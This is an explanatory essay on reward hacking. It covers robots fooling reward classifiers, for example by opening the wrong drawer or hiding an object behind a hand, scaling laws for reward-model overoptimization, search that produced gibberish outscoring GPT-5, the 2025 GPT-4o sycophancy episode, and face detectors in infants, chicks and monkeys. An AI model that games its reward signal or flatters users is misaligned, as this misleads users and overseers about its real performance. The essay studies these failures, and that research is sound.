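| Draping the cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Shelving the book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75 |

The person labelled at most 0.4% of the robot's steps, so the help took little work. The differences between 0% and 100% are too large to be luck, but with ten trials the differences between 60% and 100% could be. The trials measure how reliable a trained policy is, but they are little evidence of how often training would produce one as good.

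This result is encouraging for robotics, but less so for innate reward triggers, which have to stay fixed. The only fixed classifier in the table failed at everything, and the three successful arrangements all let the robot's behaviour change the classifier. Designers could follow the same procedure in a laboratory and then freeze the classifier, but a later learner that searched differently might still fool it.

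The questions would also be harder to use with a danger detector, which none of these experiments tested. Successes are rare early in training, so the few images with high success scores are worth checking. With a danger detector, the errors to look for are false negatives. Most of what a robot sees is safe, so these errors would be hidden among thousands of images that correctly receive low scores.

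### Was the classifier fooled?

The zeros in the table don't prove that the robot exploited the classifier. Singh and colleagues also ran each method five times on three simulated tasks, and included a reward that was always correct but came only when the robot had succeeded. With this reward, the robot failed to open a door by 45 degrees in all runs but one, and it did no better with the fixed classifier. With either method, it also failed in most runs to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table. The robot can't fool a reward that is always correct, but it gets no reward to learn from if it never happens to succeed, which is why it failed with this one.

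A policy trained on a fixed classifier could fail for the same reason, if the classifier gives nearly the same low score to everything the robot tries. To show that the robot fooled its classifier, we need to know that the score was high when the task was not done. The success rates on the real arm don't show this.

The clearest early evidence that a robot can fool its reward classifier comes from Fu and colleagues, who used a simulated robot that had to push a block to a target. The policy trained on a fixed classifier raised the log-probability to its limit without achieving the goal. A policy rewarded for the true event learned the task, though it needed much more experience, so the task wasn't too hard to learn. The evidence comes from only one simulated task and a classifier that Fu and colleagues call naive.

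OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a better-known case, also in simulation. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward came from a preference model trained on people's comparisons of short video clips. The people themselves were deceived, and the model had presumably learned their judgement correctly. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The case is therefore weak evidence about flaws in classifiers, but it shows that a robot can produce a misleading image using only its hand.

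In the accompanying paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran a test that is more relevant to a frozen trigger. They normally kept collecting comparisons while the policy learned, but in this test they collected them only at the start. Performance was poor and some policies behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. They attribute these failures to the policy changing which situations occur, so that a reward network trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward and the policy then maximises that part. An innate trigger likewise stays fixed for life while the learner's behaviour changes.

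### Vision-language models as judges

The classifiers in these experiments were small networks trained on a few dozen or a few thousand images. A model trained on much more data might not have this problem. Many roboticists now use *vision-language models*, which are trained on huge collections of images and text from the internet and can answer written questions about a video. The same model can judge any task that someone can describe in words, so roboticists don't have to build a classifier for each one.

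Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 of these models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and none did well across all tasks. Part of the difficulty is that robotics datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers created failures for training by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with an instruction the robot hadn't carried out. The two models they trained, on 45,000 scored recordings, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones.

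They also found that, on three simulated tasks, reward models with a smaller average error on held-out recordings produced policies that succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.83. This is good evidence that accuracy matters, but a correlation with the success rate doesn't show what a policy does when it fails.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model without adapting it and got much the same result as Fu's group had with a small classifier. A simulated arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and the model classified from the video whether it had succeeded. Over five runs, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model tended to label the task successful too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut, so the robot could collect reward for a half-finished task without producing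 an unusual image.

Their remedy was to rewrite the instruction given to the model. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers tested each wording on a handful of demonstrations, keeping it if it improved

(share of failures correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes correctly accepted).

The weight of 0.01 makes rejecting failures a hundred times as important as accepting successes. This fits the asymmetry described earlier, but the weighting can be too strong, because an instruction that makes the model reject everything already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeated the search several times and kept the best result. They report that the rewritten instructions improved learning across their simulated tasks and also worked on a real robot arm.

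A simpler way to reduce false positives is to require the model to be more confident before accepting a success. *VLAW* (2026) found that its vision-language model was biased towards success when it answered yes or no. It therefore accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled recordings. The threshold helps with ordinary behaviour, but a sample of 40 can't show how many errors remain above it for a policy to find. The wording of the instruction is another source of error. As its title indicates, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns rewards that change when someone paraphrases the instruction, even though the robot's movements don't.

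### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) document a failure that is harder to notice than a rising score with no successes. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language reward model that takes eight frames of a video and outputs a probability of success. They also trained policies on the simulator's own record of whether the middle drawer was open, which doesn't depend on how the scene looks. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

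| Reward in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

"Wrong drawer" means that the robot opened the upper drawer further and failed to open the middle one. With Robometer as the reward, the robot got better at the task, but on the real arm it also opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as before. The real-arm figures are imprecise. The two trained policies' wrong-drawer rates differ by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. But the same pattern appears in simulation and in runs with the larger of the two reward models that Lee and colleagues trained.

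Robometer would have passed an ordinary test of accuracy. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure looks good because only about 17% of the failures were wrong drawers, and Robometer easily recognises the rest, in which the robot mostly achieves very little:

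0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Robometer's published training recipe also ends an attempt and counts it as a success once the probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, this test accepted 89% of the attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the real successes. The model apparently recognises that the task is to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

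Why does training increase both outcomes at once? Suppose that training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy then has a simple form:

new frequency of an attempt ∝ old frequency × e^(score/β).

The average score was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong drawers, which implies about 0.18 for all other failures. If every attempt received the average score for its group and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%, both replacing low-scoring failures. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than opening the right one, as long as it scores higher than the average of the attempts it can replace.

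Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the target, and the scores to compare were those for these two outcomes. In one arrangement of the cubes, the decoy scored higher, 0.67 against 0.55, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements with the same reward model, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. The rule's predictions were right for all nine sets of training runs, although the researchers applied it to two of them only afterwards.

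They also found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%.

The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, and training made this mistake more common. Early in training, a false positive like this may be more likely than a laundry pattern that scores as a smile, because the robot comes across it without searching.

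### What can a robot put in front of its camera?

In the documented cases, robots fooled the classifiers by lifting a nut without placing it, opening the wrong drawer, or holding a hand in front of an object. None of these cases involved anything like the faint pixel patterns that fool image classifiers, probably in part for physical reasons.

An 84 by 84 colour image contains 21,168 numbers. Seven numbers describe the position of a seven-jointed arm, and six more describe the position of a rigid object such as a mug, three for its location and three for its orientation. If the camera, the light and everything else stay fixed, a robot that moves one mug can vary only these 13 quantities, so it can't set each pixel value independently. It can therefore produce almost none of the images that a gradient search could, and no movement of the mug will produce the pattern that fooled the linear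 smile detector.

But the robot needs only one false positive among the images it can produce. The policy trained by Fu and colleagues had only a simulated arm and a block to work with, but still reached the top of the reward scale. Limited control makes the search harder, but also leaves the robot far fewer possibilities to try.

Learning also favours errors that the robot can reproduce despite small changes in position. Suppose the robot's placement of a mug varies evenly over 10 mm. If the classifier misfires only when the mug is within a particular tenth of a millimetre, the robot gets its reward in 1% of attempts, compared with every attempt if the misfire covers the whole 10 mm. For similar reasons, learning favours errors that survive changes in light and camera noise, as an open drawer does. To fool a reward model that scores several frames, such as Robometer, the scene must also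 look right for longer than an instant.

So the physical world seems to protect a robot's classifier mainly against fragile errors, and much less against confusions between things that really look alike. The best evidence is the wrong-drawer policies, which learned their mistake in simulation and repeated it on a real arm with a real camera.

The protection also depends on what is in the room. A cloth can take far more shapes than a mug, and a robot with a pen or a printer can make images that it couldn't make by arranging furniture. A screen gives it the most control. If the household robot can choose what a tablet displays, it can vary about as many quantities as its camera records, although glare and noise will still obscure the finest patterns. Broad, regular patterns like those Nguyen and colleagues evolved should survive better. The robot could also trigger a smile detector without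 such patterns, by playing a film of people smiling.

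## What happens to true success as the learner optimizes harder?

Researchers have used language models to measure how a learner's real performance changes as it optimizes harder against a reward model, which is a detector of approval. They chose language models because these write the reward model's input themselves and can easily be run thousands of times, whereas robot experiments are slow.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the detector is a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers, and a language model is trained on its score. This score is the *proxy reward*, and the quality the designers wanted it to measure is the *true reward*. Both usually rise at first. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower true reward.

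### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. A language model writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger n means harder optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 is likely to be one the reward model overrates.

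The amount of optimization is usually given as the KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy gives answer x the probability Q(x) and the new policy gives it P(x), then

KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model used to give a certain flattering answer 1% of the time and now gives it half the time, while its other answers have become rarer in proportion. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

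For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can calculate the KL for best-of-n sampling by ranking all the answers the model might write by score. Let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Choosing the best of n answers multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·u^(n−1), and KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the chosen answers, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

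The formula gives 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It assumes the model never writes the same answer twice, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the reward model prefers "yes", the best of 1,000 answers is almost always "yes". The divergence is then log 2, about 0.7, rather than 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a new way to estimate the actual divergence.

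### True reward rises, then falls

Paying people to judge answers at every stage of optimization would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

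If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

true reward = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n,

true reward = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes how fast true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's flaws later reduce it. The proxy reward kept rising, eventually almost linearly with d.

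As an invented example, take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, and suppose that the proxy reward is 1.2 × d.

| d | n | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 3.16 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 1.16 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 6.0 | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = a/(2b), which is 2.5 here, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Someone who saw only the proxy column would think that the answers kept improving. But true reward falls slowly as n grows. Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses less than a tenth of the gain, and returning to the starting level would take about 200 billion answers to a question, which nobody could sample.

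Training can go much further than sampling. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, KL grew only with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, so d grew about in proportion to the steps. Reinforcement learning also needed more KL to reach the same true reward, so a given KL value doesn't mean the same amount of optimization for both methods. Under its law, true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and gets back to zero about 2.7 times as far out. (The law can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

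Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and its prediction held.

These curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look quite different. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the chosen answer with n = 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how a small network's scores differ from those of a large network of the same type, so it cannot detect errors that they share.

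### Why harder optimization lowers true reward

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

(variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gain is disappointing, but it never becomes a loss.

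Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones. The smile detector's high score for a wall of mouths would be the same kind of error.

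True success doesn't always fall as the learner optimizes harder. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, a bounded true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimization increases or turns exactly once. It might rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Designers can't tell from the theorem which of these to expect from a given reward model, so they still have to measure the true reward.

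Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their laws to more capable learners. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might break down once a model could. A learner that understood its own trigger could manipulate it deliberately, so the laws might not hold for it.

### Do larger reward models and more data help?

A larger reward model had a smaller *b*, so true reward peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed. In the invented example, halving *b* to 0.1 would double the peak to 2.5 and move it to *d* = 5.

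More data also helped once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a great deal, but showing the same comparisons four times made no difference.

A language model policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. This is mildly reassuring about stronger learners, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

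*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures the dependence on data more exactly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels were free of noise. A curve in log M fit almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

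They also derived a ceiling on the gain, from a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With few comparisons, extra KL soon stops raising the ceiling, because the data don't contain enough information about which answers are best. If the peak were simply proportional to √(log M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. Designers who want to make an approval detector safe under hard optimization should therefore not expect much from labelling alone. But no people judged answers in this study, and Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy.

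Engineers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which isn't possible with a frozen trigger. If each round starts afresh, Gao and colleagues' law predicts that k rounds add b × d × log k to the final true reward, so each further round helps less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced overoptimization but never eliminated it, and that the improvement began to level off after about three rounds.

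### Do the laws hold for other methods?

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the true reward. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

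A newer kind of reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories written by people. But when both kinds served as reward, the less accurate judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one series, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

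This complicates the evidence for judging reward models by their accuracy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out error are equally robust, whatever their size, and accuracy correlated strongly with success in the robot experiments with RoboReward. Accuracy is probably a good guide when the judges differ widely in accuracy or are of the same kind, but it seems a poor way to choose between judges with different training.

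A weakness of the story-writing result is its gold judge, a network trained on Reddit votes that agreed with held-out votes only 79% of the time. Like the winning judges, it gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare some of the best stories from both groups, it preferred those from the verdict-only group in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one of these runs, 94% of the best policy's stories began with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly.

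Training with larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best when training ended at about 460. Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL rather than steps, so the two studies don't strictly conflict, since a stronger learner may cover the same KL distance in fewer steps.

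### When a few errors are enormous

Engineers commonly reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to KL, to keep the policy close to behaviour that the reward model can score reliably. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a very small KL does not guarantee true success if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

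They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose, for instance, that it exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reward model then overrates one answer in a million by more than 100 points. A policy that gives such answers one time in 100, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about a point or more. Its KL is

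0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

A policy can get the same gain with an even smaller KL by exploiting a larger error. The reward model overrates one answer in a trillion by more than 10,000 points. Giving such answers one time in 10,000 again raises the average by at least about a point, but with a KL of only 0.002. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward while its KL shrinks towards zero. The true reward hardly moves, because at least 99.99% of the policy's answers are the same as before.

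A KL limit does prevent this if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Errors of 100 points are then so rare that a policy giving such answers one time in 100 has a KL of about 50, and the policy with errors of 10,000 points has a KL of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed in this way and unrelated to true quality, true reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

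The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a small KL exist, but not that training finds them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the result for one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score highly. The best result scored only about two points above average, and was so improbable that using it one time in 100 would require a KL of 13.

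If the errors were light-tailed and unrelated to quality, true reward should never have fallen in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, but it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were related to quality, so the answers the reward model overrated most were also bad. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

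The designers of a trigger can rule out enormous errors by capping the reward. The smile detector's threshold, for example, caps it at one point per frame. But a cap doesn't make false positives rarer, and the robot still gets the full point for each one.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A better search did find extreme scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to raise the score of a fixed reward model, in a set-up where the reward model no longer received readable language. The search used only the scores. The main reward model they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how accurately reward models judge answers. They tested two versions of the search on 100 questions with eight outputs each, and repeated the experiment on a second reward model. The table gives the average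 scores.

| Text | Top-ranked reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from search, version A | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish from search, version B | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On the top-ranked model, 97.6% of the outputs from version A and all 800 from version B scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question. Under the usual formula for preferences, version B's average lead of 26.3 points corresponds to a predicted chance of about four in a trillion that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer. Yet anyone could have seen that the outputs weren't answers, because they were repeated fragments of code and of several languages.

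This reward model generally gives random tokens low scores. Before training, version B's outputs averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of them outscored GPT-5. Reinforcement learning found the rare gibberish that scores highly, just as a single gradient step altered static so that an image classifier labeled it "trucks". This is strong evidence that a reward model can be excellent on ordinary answers and still be easily fooled by a learner guided only by its score.

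Zhang and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbot training, because they used no KL penalty and their set-up made the text unreadable by design. An ordinary chatbot starts with a policy that writes fluent language, and gibberish is so improbable under that policy that producing it would incur a very large KL penalty. Ordinary training may therefore never reach such inputs. However, a robot that learns from scratch has no sensible starting policy to stay close to, so this protection might be missing where an innate trigger is the main source of reward.

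### The GPT-4o update

A reward for approval can also go wrong without any strange inputs. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

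OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, published within days of the event. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

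Nothing suggests that a classifier misfired here. The users who pressed the thumbs-up button presumably liked the answers, so the case is more like the robot that bakes cakes for an owner with diabetes than the robot with the laundry. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise lists sycophancy among the signs of too much training that can appear even when nobody can measure exploitation of the reward model.

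The episode also shows how hard the problem can be to notice. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in it.

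## Do animal and human brains have the same weakness?

Natural selection fitted animals' innate triggers to the situations their ancestors met. If a search can find errors in smile detectors and reward models, it might find similar errors in a gull or a person. Biologists have known since the mid-twentieth century that some artificial objects draw a stronger innate response than natural ones do. More recently, neuroscientists have used neural networks to search for images that affect monkeys and people in similar ways. Most of these experiments, though, measure where a baby looks, how often a neuron fires or which button a person presses, none of which is the same as reward.

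### Newborns and three dark shapes

The natural counterpart of the household robot's smile detector is a face detector. Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved drawings past 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads to follow a drawn face more than a blank or either of two scrambled faces.

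*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a repeat of the experiment with 24 babies who were 37 minutes old on average. The experimenter didn't know which drawing she was holding. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled features through 40 and the blank outline through 21. Adding scrambled features to the outline therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face increased it by another 8.

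Morton and Johnson proposed that babies are born with a coarse template, CONSPEC. It responds to three high-contrast blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth, and it directs the baby's gaze to faces. A separate system, CONLERN, then learns what particular faces look like. This resembles Byrnes's division between a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, although CONSPEC directs attention and Byrnes is mainly concerned with reward.

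The evidence for two systems is that the early preference fades before the later one appears. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues report in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* that babies stop favouring faces in the tracking test during their second month. In a different test of how long babies look at a still picture, five-week-olds had no preference and ten-week-olds preferred the face.

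Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, suspected that the newborn's rule was cruder than a face template. A drawn face has two eyes above one mouth, so it has more in its upper half than in its lower half. They put three black squares inside a white head-shaped outline and varied the arrangement:

- When neither pattern looked like a face, 16 newborns looked at the top-heavy one for 54 seconds on average and at its upside-down version for 38.
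- When both patterns were top-heavy and only one was arranged like a face, 15 newborns showed no significant preference.
- When a face-like arrangement sat low in the outline and a different arrangement sat high, newborns preferred the one that wasn't a face.

The second result came from only 15 babies, so the test could easily have missed a small preference. The third result is more telling because the babies favoured the wrong pattern. *Can a nonspecific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?* (Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion, 2004) extended the argument to photographs of real faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) reviews this work and reports that newborns preferred a scrambled face with more features at the top over a real face. By three months, infants preferred the real face.

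Other researchers doubt that top-heaviness alone explains the preference for faces. In *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) point out that recordings of newborns' brain waves show no general preference for top-heavy patterns, and that chicks don't have one either. Newborns also lose their preference for faces when the contrast is reversed, making the features light on a dark background. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that reversing the contrast may simply make the pattern harder to see. The preference may also vary more between babies than the early work suggested. In *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* (2026), newborn girls looked longer at a face than at a mechanical object, but boys showed no preference.

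Either rule gives false positives. A template for three blobs responds to paper shapes, and a top-heavy rule responds to even more things that aren't faces. Either rule works well in a newborn's ordinary surroundings, where the caregiver's face is likely to be the most common object that fits it.

### Chicks that approach a polecat

A baby has usually seen some faces before anyone can test it, but chicks can hatch in darkness and walk soon afterwards, so experimenters can control everything the chicks have seen. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) showed newly hatched chicks and human newborns the same two pictures, a human face and a patch of noise with matching colours and spatial frequencies. Both species preferred the face.

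Older experiments show that the chick's detector is broad. Chicks approached a stuffed hen rather than a box covered with scraps of hen's pelt, and the head alone worked as well as the whole bird. But they were equally drawn to hens with their parts rearranged, to a stuffed duck, and to a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. A chick that follows the first animal it sees will usually follow its mother, because hens are common at nests.

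The best evidence that such a detector can exist before experience comes from recordings from Kobylkov and Vallortigara's laboratory. In young chicks that had never seen a face, some neurons in a higher area of the forebrain responded strongly to a schematic face and much less to an inverted or asymmetric one. The signal may have come from an earlier stage, but the researchers don't know where that stage is.

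### Does the face detector bypass the cortex?

In monkeys, the most likely site of this weakness is the superior colliculus, the midbrain structure where Byrnes places innate visual detectors. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons there and found 216 that responded to their images (*Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, 2014). The neurons responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and more slowly to photographs and line drawings of faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara are cautious about this kind of evidence because the neurons responded to upside-down patterns as well as upright ones.

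In a later, stricter test, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) showed two macaques 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. They matched the categories for contrast, size and spatial frequency, so that brighter or busier pictures alone couldn't explain a preference for faces. Within 50 milliseconds, many of the 222 neurons they recorded responded more strongly to faces. A classifier using the neurons' combined responses could tell faces from other objects with 80% accuracy after 60 milliseconds and 92% after 100. Its early accuracy at telling upright faces from inverted ones was only 59%.

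A detector with 80% accuracy is useful for directing the eyes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 objects in view are faces, and that the detector misclassifies a fifth of the faces and a fifth of the other objects. It then picks out 4 faces and 19 other things. A wasted glance does a monkey little harm, and its eyes and cortex can correct the mistake a moment later. But if each detection were also a reward, most of the reward would come from false positives, even before anyone searched for them.

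Yu and colleagues then tested whether the signal reaches the colliculus without passing through the cortex. They injected a drug that temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the visual cortex. In the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys failed to look at a target on 90% of attempts, up from 13%. The colliculus neurons almost entirely stopped responding to images, including faces. Direct nerve fibres from the eye to the colliculus make up about 10% of the eye's output, according to Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024), *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, but they weren't enough to keep the neurons responding normally.

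This finding complicates Byrnes's argument that innate detectors need their own visual processing because the cortex learns from scratch. But the detector may depend only on the first stage of the visual cortex. Yu and colleagues imitated that stage with a fixed set of filters for edges of different sizes and orientations. A simple classifier trained on the filters' output again separated faces from other objects about 80% of the time. If this stage develops nearly the same way in every monkey, an innate circuit could use its output. The monkeys were adults that had seen many faces, so the experiment can't show whether the preference was innate.

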